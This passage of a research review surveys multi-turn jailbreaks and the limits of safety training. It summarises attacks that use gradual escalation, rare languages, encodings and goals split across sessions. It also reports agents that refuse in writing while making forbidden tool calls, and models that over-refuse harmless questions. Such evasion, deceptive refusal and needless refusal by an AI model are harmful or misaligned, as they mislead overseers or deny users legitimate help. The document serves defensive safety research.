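A better comparison is between two versions of the same 3B model, one trained on single prompts and the other on conversations, given the same conversational test. After supervised training, the single-prompt version had a pass rate of 21.8%, against 41.6% for the conversation version. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 17.1% and 55.5%. This strongly supports adding conversations to the training data, at least when the test resembles that data. The supervised conversations also mattered more than the adaptive tutor. Leaving them out cut the full method's score to 24.5%, while leaving out the tutor's adaptive attacks cut it only to 51.1%.

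The larger 7B model complicates this result. On it, SaFeR-VLM, which uses reinforcement learning on single prompts, passed 55.2% of the conversational tests, while supervised training on conversations reached only 50.3%. SaFeR-VLM's training method more than made up for the lack of conversations in its data. The full SaFeR-Steer method still did best, at 64.9%.

### Whether the models learned more than the attacks they saw

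Rahman, Guo, Hu and their colleagues all tested their models mainly on attacks from the same program or process that produced the training data. A model could do well on these tests by learning patterns in the attacks, such as the roles the attacker tends to adopt or the way it phrases a final request. The model might then fail against a person who pursued the same goal differently.

One reply is that MTSA training also helped on single prompts, which have no conversational script to recognise. It cut the rate of unsafe replies to BeaverTails prompts from 24.5% to 11.5% on Zephyr and from 21.5% to 10.4% on Llama 2. Guo and colleagues also compared MTSA with MART, an earlier method that they describe as limited to single-turn exchanges. On Zephyr, MART lowered the BeaverTails rate only to 15.5%, so the model trained on conversations did better even on single prompts. MART also cut the success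 rate of MTSA's multi-turn attack from 74.5% to 48.5%, which shows that single-turn training partly carried over to conversations.

SaFeR-Steer also improved single-turn safety. Its gains on two of the single-turn tests, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, are less surprising because some of its training conversations were developed from prompts in those datasets. But the 3B model also improved on three test sets that did not supply training prompts, most of all on MM-SafetyBench, where its pass rate rose from 36.1% to 81.1%.

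XGuard-Train did not have the same benefit. On Llama, the attack success rate rose from 2.3% to 8.3% on DAN, a collection of user-written, single-message jailbreaks, and from 10% to 18% on Jailbreak Trigger, another single-turn test. On Qwen, the rate rose slightly on DAN and fell from 8.75% to 5.5% on Jailbreak Trigger. The starting rates were low, which left little room for improvement, but the increases on Llama show that conversational training can weaken single-turn safety.

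The gains from MTSA and SaFeR-Steer make pure memorisation unlikely, but a model can get better at recognising openly harmful requests without getting better at noticing an unfamiliar kind of escalation. Tests on attack methods absent from the training data give more direct evidence about the second ability, especially when independent researchers run them.

Guo and colleagues ran two such tests. On Zephyr, the success rate of ActorAttack fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and that of RedQueen, another multi-turn attack, fell from 57.5% to 19.5%. These are large improvements, but the attacks were not wholly unfamiliar. The researchers had designed their attacker's tactics by sorting existing multi-turn methods into four types, and they cite both ActorAttack and RedQueen as earlier work of this kind.

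Hu and colleagues tested their 3B model on SafeMT, an independent set of conversations with images (unrelated to SafeMTData despite the similar name). Training lowered the attack success rate by about three-quarters in two-turn conversations (from 25.6% to 6.2%), but by little more than a third in eight-turn conversations (from 33.5% to 20.8%). A lack of long examples does not obviously explain the difference, since nearly half of the supervised training conversations had at least seven turns.

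## The view that each repair leaves another kind of input uncovered

A more pessimistic view is that multi-turn jailbreaks are one case of a general problem, and that adding conversations to the training data only moves the failure to some other kind of input. Even if this training made refusals as reliable over ten turns as over one, a user could still change the form of a request without changing the harm. They could switch language, put part of the request in an image, encode the text, or hand the task to an AI agent that acts through tools.

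### The argument and its count

The argument has three premises. Models learn refusals from a finite set of contexts. The inputs they receive in use vary along many dimensions. And an attacker chooses which inputs to try, so a weakness that ordinary users would almost never encounter can matter as much as a common one. If all three hold, a developer who covers one dimension leaves the attacker free to try another.

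Six dimensions with five values each (five languages, five conversation lengths and so on) give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A developer who starts from a plain English prompt and varies one dimension at a time covers 1 + 6 × 4 = 25 of them, or 0.16%. Adding every prompt that differs from the starting point in two dimensions brings the total to 265, still under 2%. A model that refused in 99% of the combinations would fail in about 156, any one of which would be enough for an attacker.

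The count proves little unless refusals fail to carry over from the combinations in the data to the rest. If each change weakened refusals by a fixed amount, regardless of the other dimensions, 25 tests would be enough to predict the other 15,600 results. The argument holds only if the dimensions interact, so that a model that is safe in Swahili and safe in long conversations can still fail in a long conversation in Swahili. Developers can also cover several dimensions together, as SaFeR-Steer did with conversations that include images. How far refusals carry over in practice has to be measured, since the proof in *TRACE* shows only that they aren't guaranteed to.

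### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave this kind of failure its usual name, mismatched generalization. A model is first trained on a huge and varied collection of text, which teaches it to follow requests in many forms. Safety training uses far less data and covers fewer forms. When a harmful request comes in a form that only the first stage covered, the model can understand it but may not have learned to refuse it.

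Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, and labelled the replies by hand. Every role-play attack on Claude v1.3 failed, including one that worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4, apparently because Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role play. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks on Claude v1.3 succeeded. The repair also made Claude v1.3 refuse even a harmless question when it came in a role-play prompt.

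The same results give some evidence that dimensions interact. Three simple attacks, used separately on Claude v1.3, succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of the 32 requests, so together they succeeded on at most 17. An attack that combined all three succeeded on 21, including at least four on which none of the three worked alone. These numbers are small, and the GPT-4 results don't show the same thing, because the separate attacks could together account for all of the combined attack's successes. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes its own tests of compound attacks as confirming mismatched generalization.

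New abilities can also open new gaps. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, so attacks that used it mostly confused the model. GPT-4 could read Base64 and answered some of the harmful requests written in it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as capable as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) gives an example with two widely used guardrail models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, whose underlying language models recovered between 0% and 2% of text in eleven common encodings. Such a filter offers little protection against requests in an encoding that the chat model behind it can read.

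Besides mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues proposed one other cause, a conflict between training goals that reward a model both for following instructions and for refusing some of them. More varied data would not remove that conflict.

### Rare languages and encodings in newer models

One early way to get past a model's refusal was to translate the harmful request into a language with little text online. MultiJail, a test set in ten languages, documented the effect, and *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reports that the gap between languages had nearly closed when the test was rerun on 13 newer models. Those models gave unsafe replies to 24.5% of the prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, against 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did very slightly better in the first three languages than in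 the other four, but the unsafe rate in the first three was 17.4 points higher for Llama 3.1 8B and 8.8 points higher for Mistral Large 3.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages, of which MultiJail includes only Swahili. GPT-5.6 Sol scored replies from 0 to 100 for how well they handled the risk in a request, and separately for language quality.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages |
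|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 |

The gap is small for the two commercial models and large for the open ones. But the open models also wrote these languages badly, and Llama 3.1 8B could hardly write them at all. Mismatched generalization means a model is able to help but fails to refuse, so a low safety score is poor evidence of it when the model can barely form a sentence. Weak language skills can also raise a safety score. Azime and colleagues found many replies that gave no help only because they were garbled or incomplete, and a simple count of unhelpful replies would record them as refusals. When they fine-tuned two small models on their own examples, many of those garbled replies became proper refusals.

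*LSR* (2026) found a much wider gap in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in four West African languages. The test used only 14 prompts, so each one changes a refusal rate by about seven percentage points. *AfriGuard* found a five-point gap for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the two tests measured different things, so the smaller gap doesn't establish progress.

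There is less evidence on encodings. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Base64 had a limited effect on two Qwen2.5 models, with 18% to 21% of their replies scoring above 0.3 on a harm scale from 0 to 1. None of the models in that study could decode a simple letter-substitution cipher, which is the only reason they were safe from it. Less familiar encodings still work on stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5, according to *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026). Long, Peng and colleagues, in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, likewise found that refusals often fail when the form of the language is changed systematically but its meaning can still be recovered.

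Well-known gaps have narrowed, at least in the strongest models, while less familiar kinds of input still cause failures. We would see this pattern if every repair left another gap, but also if training were slowly approaching full coverage and had not yet reached it.

### Making the form matter less

Developers may not need to cover every form if they can make a model respond to the content alone. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, define the goal this way: for any set of inputs that mean the same thing, a safe reply to one guarantees a safe reply to the others. (A model that fails on all of them also meets this definition, so it has to be safe on at least one form to begin with.)

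Their remedy is a guardrail that rewrites each input as a plain English instruction before the model decides whether to refuse. If the rewriting works, it converts all 15,625 forms to the one that safety training covers best. The four messages about Martin would become a request for a cruel message about him to post in the team's chat, which an ordinary chatbot would decline. Broomfield and colleagues report that rewriting significantly increased refusals of harmful inputs without causing over-refusal. However, the parity requirement still applies, because the rewriting model has to understand the input at least as well as the model it protects. Their multi-turn tests also split a fixed text over several messages, so they don't show whether a rewriter would detect gradual escalation.

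In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) try to get the same effect through training. They took 1,000 safe and unsafe cases from public datasets and converted each into up to five forms: a prompt, a reply, a multi-turn conversation, an agent trace (the log of an AI agent's steps and tool calls) and a trace of several agents working together. They then fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter guardrail model on these examples.

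Part of the training is ordinary classification, in which the model learns to label each input safe or unsafe. A second part matches inputs that come from the same case. The model turns each input i into a vector z_i of length 1. Let P(i) be the other renderings of the same case with the same label. Training reduces

loss_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(z_i·z_p / τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(z_i·z_a / τ) ]

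where τ is a positive constant and the sum in the denominator runs over the other inputs in the same training batch. The product z_i·z_p is largest when two vectors point in the same direction. The loss therefore falls as renderings of one case move together and other cases move away. If Martin's case were in the data, the blunt request and the four-turn conversation would end up with similar vectors, and the classifier would have to judge both by what they have in common. A third part of the training, calibration, teaches the model to be only as confident as its accuracy warrants.

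The table gives F1 scores on three tests of unfamiliar inputs. F1, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe and the share of unsafe inputs that the model flags. ATBench consists of agent logs. In the other two tests, the model judges whether behaviour breaks a written policy.

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
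|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guardrail (Qwen3Guard 0.6B) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuned with classification only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| With matching added | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| UniGuard (matching and calibration) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 | 55.5 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 | 75.1 |

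Some results support this view. The original guardrail scored between 75 and 85 on four tests of single prompts but only 9.8 on agent logs. PolicyGuard did best on the policy test it was built for but even worse than the original guardrail on agent logs. Other results are more encouraging. It took only 1,000 cases to raise the original guardrail's average by 45.12 points, and its average on ordinary prompts and replies fell by only 0.35. AgentDoG, which specialises in agent logs, also did fairly well on policies, and GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, had the highest average.

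Most of UniGuard's gain came from the more varied data. Fine-tuning with classification alone accounts for 32 of the 45 points, and matching added the other 13. Pham and colleagues credit matching with 20.5 points because they measured its effect with calibration switched on, and calibration without matching lowers the score. Matching did bring inputs from the same case closer together, as intended. The input closest to a given one came from the same case 3% of the time before training and 43% afterwards.

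The tests are also "unseen" only in a limited sense. The training data included agent traces, and ATBench differs from them mainly in the format of its logs. The policy tests use rules that the training cases did not contain, but neither kind of test adds a wholly new dimension. When Pham and colleagues removed agent and multi-agent traces from the training data, performance on the new tests suffered most, as one would expect from the coverage argument. They make no claim about entirely new tools or areas of harm.

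UniGuard is also a classifier that only has to label an input, whereas a chat model in Martin's conversation has to decide at turn 3 how far to sharpen the jokes and then write them. No one attacked UniGuard by adapting to its weaknesses, so the part of the argument about an attacker's choice remains untested for it.

### From chat to agents with tools

Tool use is a harder test of whether refusals carry over from chat, because the model can do harm by acting as well as by writing. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched versions of each harmful request, one for chat and others for a model with tools such as a patient database or a payment system. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected data or skipped a required approval. The last two columns of the table below count only requests that the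 same model had refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call despite refusal in chat | Same, with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 4% |

The rules were triggered in only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, so false alarms can't explain these rates. Wording may explain part of them, because only the tool versions named particular tools. Command R's figure is low mostly because it made tool calls for only 11% of the harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe.

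Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with refusing. This activity was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activity correlated with unsafe tool calls. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. So the refusal learned in chat seems to be partly present when tools are available, but less active.

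In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that six leading models sometimes refused a request in writing but made a forbidden tool call in the same run. With instructions that encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. With safety instructions, the range was 1.0% to 31.3%. The study counted any attempt to reach the protected data, so in some of these runs the model may have looked at the records and then declined to pass them on. Much of Claude's lead came from avoiding tools. Under neutral instructions it used none in 74% of runs, and when the six models did use tools, only 11% to 24% of their runs were free of forbidden calls.

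Models that take images show a similar weakness. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that they consistently refused less often with tools than without across three sets of tests. Showing the model the original request and image again just before its final reply restored some of the refusals, which suggests that the request had become less prominent as tool results accumulated. An early request could also become less prominent as a conversation gets longer.

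These failures are substantial, but a few sentences of instruction reduced them considerably in most models. This fits better with models that can recognise the harm but don't reliably act on it in this setting than with models that can't recognise it.

Tool use also makes it harder to assume that the harm stays the same when the form of an input changes. Whether an agent may open a patient's record depends on who has authorised it, which may become clear only partway through the task. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built 4,000 tasks to distinguish excessive caution from unsafe compliance and ordinary incompetence. Adding a small module that adjusted the agent's decisions as it worked improved completion of authorised tasks by 18.2% on average and blocking of unsafe actions by 5.4%. A model that had only learned to refuse more would have blocked more unsafe actions but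 probably completed fewer authorised tasks.

### Goals split across separate sessions

A user can also spread a goal over several conversations so that none contains all of it. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared three ways of presenting the same set of subtasks to nine models, using two harmful goals and a total of 1,080 runs. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the subtasks came in one message, 26% when they came over several turns and 37.4% when each had its own session. An attempt counted as successful if it produced at least half of what the goal required. In the separate sessions, an attacking program kept talking to the model until each subtask was done, so extra attempts may account for some of the increase. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise.

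Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, asked eight models harmless-looking questions derived from 600 harmful goals. About 90% of the answers contained no refusal, and within two model families, the larger models could supply more useful pieces of information. A model that refused such questions would also turn away the many people who ask them innocently, so the high answer rate is not a fault in itself.

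Better coverage in the training data cannot fully solve this problem. In a single conversation about Martin, a model could learn to use the evidence in the history. But if a user opens a new chat and asks the model to shorten some unkind jokes about an unnamed man, the chat contains no evidence of where the jokes came from. Both studies therefore propose defences outside the chat model. Isak and Dressman keep a record of the potentially harmful components that each user has obtained over time. Liao and colleagues search earlier sessions for questions that serve the same hidden goal and give them together to a guardrail model.

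### Success on first contact

If safety training is gradually teaching models to recognise harm in any form, models should fail less badly on each new kind of input, even before developers train on it. If developers are only patching individual gaps, these first failures should stay as severe as ever, however well the earlier repairs hold.

The quantity to follow is

first-contact gap = attack success rate in the new form − attack success rate for the same goals as plain prompts

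measured before the developer trains on the new form, with the same judge and number of attempts on both sides. Gaps of 50, 30 and 12 points for three successive dimensions would point to convergence, and gaps of 50, 48 and 51 to patching. In both cases, a later test on all three dimensions might find every gap closed. That is why the MultiJail rerun can't settle the matter, since developers had had years to respond to the original result.

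*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators report the difference between the success rates of known and novel attacks, which is close to this measure. The published results don't yet form a series over time. The gaps of two and five points for the best models in *AfriGuard* are encouraging, but language is an old dimension. The tool-use results are worse, but they come from different models, tasks and scoring rules.

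Developers seldom disclose their training data, so evaluators building such a series would need to keep new tests private to be sure they were measuring first contact. They would also have to choose the dimensions in advance, because researchers tend to publish the ones where attacks work, and a series drawn from those would show a failure at every first contact. Finally, each model should have to complete harmless tasks in the new form. Otherwise, a model that can't read an encoding would count as safe, and its first failure would appear only once a later version could read it.

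## The view that single prompts would suffice with a better training objective

Another explanation is that the failure comes from the training objective (the quantity that training minimizes) rather than the data. On this view, single prompts already contain the information a model needs to learn which requests to refuse, but models learn it poorly with the usual objectives. If so, developers could keep their existing data and change only the objective.

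The main evidence is TRACE, a method that Li and colleagues published in October 2026. TRACE trains only on single prompts, yet models trained with it resisted seven multi-turn attacks better than models trained on the same prompts with seven other methods. (Miah and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated method in August 2026, which trains a model to reason about the whole conversation.)

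### How the usual losses fall short

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's reply. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the version without safety training begin with "I cannot fulfill", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 5.4%, as judged by GPT-4. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer to chat models that had almost never complied, the models completed it more than half the time.

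A conversation may create a similar situation. By turn 4 of the conversation about Martin, the model has already written unkind jokes, and if it has learned to be careful mainly about how it opens a reply, it may keep writing them. The parallel is loose, though, because the model still opens a new reply at each turn.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, traced part of the problem to direct preference optimisation. Its loss depends only on how far the safe reply has gained on the rejected one. Write r₊ and r₋ for the factors by which training has so far changed the probabilities of the safe and the rejected reply. Training then pushes the safe reply up, and the rejected one down, with a strength proportional to

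w = r₋^β / (r₊^β + r₋^β)

At the start, both factors are 1 and w is 0.5. Suppose training makes the rejected reply 100 times less likely and leaves the safe reply as it was. With β = 0.5, w drops to about 0.09. Training has nearly stopped, although the model is no more likely to give the safe reply than before.

Their own method, DOOR, separates the two aims so that the training signal towards the safe reply does not weaken. It also trains the model to refuse after a harmful answer has begun. A version called W-DOOR gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for a refusal. On Llama 3 8B, W-DOOR cut the success rate of attacks that supply a harmful opening from 54.7% to 3.4%, but the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell only from 52.1% to 44.7%. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the multi-turn rate fell further, from 55.4% to 34.7%. Zhao and colleagues suggested that the gains in conversations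 were small because the training data contained none. TRACE also trains without conversations, so it tests whether a different objective can achieve the gains that they thought might require conversations in the training data.

### Why a low loss guarantees nothing

Li and colleagues begin with the result that a low loss on fixed prompts does not by itself limit the risk in a conversation. They measure this risk as R, the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation of T turns.

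The proof uses an attacker who opens with a message longer than any training prompt, which is possible because the training set is finite. Every later history contains that message, so none of the histories appears in the training set. Suppose two models treat every training prompt identically, but on all other inputs one always replies safely and the other never does. Their losses are equal, but R is 0 for the first model and T for the second.

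This result favours neither single prompts nor conversations, because a set of training conversations also has a longest entry. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it applies to TRACE as well. The result also doesn't describe how real models behave, since a network that refuses 400 harmful requests will not respond arbitrarily to all other requests.

Another part of the proof explains the use of single tokens instead of whole replies. Suppose a harmful reply has two tokens. The original model writes the first with probability 0.5 and, once it has, writes the second with probability 0.95. Training lowers the first probability to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged. The whole reply is now 50 times less likely, which lowers a preference loss. But if something in a conversation gets the model to write the first token, it still writes the second with probability 0.95.

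### When refusals would carry over

The positive result states what would have to be true for training on single prompts to reduce risk in conversations. It pairs dangerous points in a conversation with points in rejected replies from the training data, based on the harmful intent of the request. In Martin's case, it could pair the moment at turn 4 when the model starts to write the two cruel lines with a similar moment in the rejected reply to a prompt that openly asks for a humiliating message.

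Write Q(c) for the probability that a model's next token at point c is unsafe, and c̄ for the matching point in the training data. Three steps lead from the training data to the conversation:

Q_new(c) ≤ e^ε Q_new(c̄) ≤ e^(ε−Δ) Q_old(c̄) ≤ e^(2ε−Δ) Q_old(c)

The middle step is what training achieves on the single prompt, and the outer two assume that the prompt and the conversation are not too different. Adding up over all dangerous points gives the bound

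R ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε−Δ))]B + L

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R, conversation risk | The expected number of unsafe replies when an attacker converses with the trained model |
| B, base risk budget | The original model's probability of an unsafe next token, added up over the dangerous points in those same conversations |
| ρ, covered share | The share of B at points with a match in the training data where training reduced the unsafe probability enough |
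| Δ, suppression | The size of that reduction: training divides the unsafe probability at the match by at least e^Δ |
| ε, transfer slack | How far the conversation and its match may differ: by a factor of at most e^ε in each of the two outer steps |
| L, leakage | Any increase in unsafe probability that training causes at the remaining points |

Suppose B = 1, L = 0.05 and Δ = 3, so that training divides the probability of an unsafe response to the training prompts by about 20.

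| Covered share ρ | Transfer slack ε | Limit on R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.05 |

Halving the covered share nearly doubles the limit. In the last row, the two outer steps each allow a factor of about 4.5, so together they allow a factor of 20, which cancels the entire effect of training.

The disagreement over training data is largely about the sizes of these quantities. People who think conversations are a distinct kind of input expect a large ε, because the history changes how the model responds to the same intent. Those who think every repair leaves other inputs uncovered expect a small ρ or a large L. The argument for single prompts holds only if ρ is large and both ε and L are small. Li and colleagues did not estimate any of these quantities, but they note that researchers could check the assumption about ε directly after specifying the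 pairs and the list of unsafe tokens. Looser pairing would raise ρ, but it would usually raise ε too.

B measures the original model's unsafe probabilities in conversations that the trained model had, so it also differs from the original model's own risk. If the trained model keeps the compliments in the roast at turn 3, the attacker may try a different route, and B then counts dangerous points on that route. The original model would never have reached them, because it would have sharpened the jokes and given the attacker what they wanted. An R far below B therefore doesn't prove that the trained model is safer than the original. B can also be large, since it adds up probabilities over many tokens. If B were 5, the limit in the table's first row would be 1.59 unsafe replies, which doesn't limit the chance of getting at least one.

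A theorem about ordinary dialogue, not safety, gives a reason to expect trouble in long conversations. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, consider a model trained on fixed conversation histories. If it departs from the model in those histories by an amount d at each turn, the resulting difference in total reward over H turns is at most proportional to

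d × H(H + 1)/2

That is 15d for five turns and 55d for ten, because an early departure changes every later history. This is an upper limit, so real losses may grow much more slowly. The condition for any gain in *TRACE* (Δ > 2ε, if there is no leakage) doesn't include the number of turns, but the two bounds are consistent because coverage, slack and leakage can all get worse as a conversation gets longer. Wang and colleagues prove the same kind of limit for training on live conversations with a simulated user who behaves differently from real people.

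### How TRACE trains a model

TRACE starts from ordinary preference pairs. It first decides how much each token of the safe reply should count. For this it uses a copy of the model from which someone has removed the internal direction associated with refusing. The score of token j is

r_j = log π₀(token j) − log π_copy(token j)

where π₀ is the original model. A high score means that the original is much likelier than the copy to write this token, which suggests that the token belongs to a refusal.

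The method then adds evidence from later in the reply, counting each further step at a discount λ:

G_j = r_j + λG_{j+1}

Suppose a refusal begins with "I", which scores 0.6, followed by "can't", which scores 1.0, and every later token scores 0. With λ = 0.5, "can't" gets a total of 1.0 and "I" gets 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.1. "I" gets the higher total because it leads to "can't". W-DOOR uses only each token's own score, so it would rank "can't" higher. TRACE converts the totals into token weights, kept within fixed limits so that no token dominates, and uses them to train the model to write the safe reply.

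On the rejected reply, TRACE picks up to ten positions where training has made the recorded harmful token more likely, or has reduced its probability least. At each position, it trains against that token and the model's ten most likely tokens, because a model taught to avoid one cruel word could otherwise use another.

The last part discourages large changes to the model. The gradient of a loss tells a training program how to adjust each parameter, and its length ‖∇Loss‖ measures how strongly the loss calls for change. TRACE adds a penalty on that length:

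total loss = Loss + c‖∇Loss‖

where Loss is the sum of the losses on the safe and the rejected replies and c is a positive constant. Other methods usually protect general ability by mixing in harmless examples, which TRACE does not need.

TRACE's treatment of alternatives may not work reliably. To apply the bound to TRACE, Li and colleagues have to assume that training suppresses every unsafe alternative in the set and makes no other unsafe token more likely. Even then, the set must contain most of the unsafe tokens. If it misses a tenth of the unsafe probability, the limit in the first row of the worked example rises from 0.36 to 0.56. Their analysis also shows that, with the settings they used, the loss directly lowers an alternative's score only if the whole set holds less than half of the model's probability, and raises it otherwise. A language model's ten most likely tokens often hold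 more than half of its probability.

### The test against seven multi-turn attacks

Li and colleagues trained five open models on 400 single-prompt records, with requests from two public safety test sets. Most of the safe replies were short refusals, with a median of 14 words. They compared their method with seven others, including plain supervised training, direct preference optimisation, DOOR and W-DOOR.

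Five of the attacks, including ActorAttack, Crescendo and X-Teaming, generated their messages live in response to each trained model. The other two replayed fixed messages, one of them using conversations written by Scale's red-teamers. The HarmBench classifier judged the replies in the Scale conversations, and GPT-4o mini judged the rest. An attack counted as successful if any reply in the conversation was harmful.

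The table shows success rates averaged over the seven attacks.

| Model | As released | Best rival method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.26% | 53.13% | 26.55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.87% | 58.91% | 27.14% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 56.45% | 49.90% | 27.31% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | No reliable figure | 42.76% | 29.49% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.14% | 54.68% | 34.43% |
| Average | | 51.88% | 28.98% |

TRACE had the lowest rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. Scores on two tests of general ability, MMLU and HellaSwag, fell by at most 1.23 points.

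On Llama 3.1 8B, five of the seven rival methods raised the average attack success rate slightly above its level before this training, by less than two points. On Qwen 3.6 27B, all seven raised it, by 7.5 to 12.3 points. More training on single prompts with the usual losses can evidently fail to help at all in conversations. This fits the claim that the objective matters, but it fits equally well with the claim that the data are wrong.

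TRACE distinguishes between these claims because it roughly halved the attack success rate using the same 400 records. A lack of conversations in the data therefore can't explain all of the failure. But the remaining rates are too high to conclude that single prompts suffice. X-Teaming still succeeded 53.96% of the time on average, and 76.73% on Qwen 3.5 9B. Part of that success comes from persistence, since X-Teaming typically used about 70 turns for each goal.

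Li and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version | Average success of the seven attacks |
|---|---|
| TRACE in full | 27.14% |
| Token weights without later evidence (λ = 0) | 43.55% |
| Original model in place of the copy that cannot refuse | 42.08% |
| No training against rejected replies | 34.91% |
| No gradient penalty | 20.89% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 58.91% |
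| Direct preference optimisation with TRACE's weighted loss added | 41.25% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the weights on the safe reply. Replacing the refusal-free copy with the original model makes every score zero, so the scores no longer favour any token, and the result is about 15 points worse. Li and colleagues warn that this replacement also causes a numerical problem, which may account for some of the difference. Weights based only on each token's own score did no better. The benefit therefore comes from looking ahead to later tokens, although looking too far ahead removes most of it. With λ = 0.9, the average was 40.26%.

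These results are in tension with the finding that safety training is already concentrated in a reply's first few tokens, since looking ahead tends to move weight towards the start. TRACE also acts deeper in the reply when it trains against rejected answers, but removing that part worsened results less than removing the forward-looking weights. Perhaps a firmer opening is enough in many conversations, because each new turn gives the model another chance to open with a refusal.

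### The cost in refused harmless requests

Training on hundreds of short refusals could lower attack success just by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. MMLU and HellaSwag can't detect this, because they measure which of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability, and the model never has to write a reply.

Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B for over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts, which superficially resemble harmful requests. The share of these prompts that the model refused rose from 5.48% to 17.23%. The size of the increase depended on ξ, the distance at which TRACE takes a second reading of the gradient to estimate the gradient penalty.

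| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe prompts refused | Average success of the seven attacks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 5.48% | 59.87% |
| W-DOOR | 11.75% | 59.28% |
| TRACE, ξ = 0.01 | 12.15% | 31.32% |
| TRACE, ξ = 0.05 (the main setting) | 17.23% | 27.14% |
| TRACE, ξ = 0.2 | 47.52% | 23.63% |

The comparison with W-DOOR is the best evidence that TRACE does more than increase refusals. At ξ = 0.01, the two models refused about the same share of safe prompts, but attacks succeeded about half as often against the TRACE model. Moving from that setting to the main one added four points of protection and five points of over-refusal. The highest setting was clearly a poor tradeoff.

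However, the two 27-billion-parameter models used ξ = 0.2, the setting at which Llama refused nearly half of the safe prompts. Their training was much lighter, with two passes over the data instead of ten and changes only to a small set of added parameters. They may therefore not have the same problem, but no one measured their refusals.

XSTest also consists of single prompts. A model that had learned to refuse more often in long conversations, whether or not they are harmful, would do well against multi-turn attacks and could still pass XSTest. In one conversation that Li and colleagues publish, a user asks about common criticisms of political leaders, then asks which ones people most often direct at the current president. The model declines and describes such criticism as illegal or harmful. The multi-turn attack test counts this refusal as a successful defence, though Li and colleagues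 present it as over-refusal. Testing models on harmless conversations that match the attacks in length and topic would show how common such refusals are.

### Errors and choices that affect the comparison

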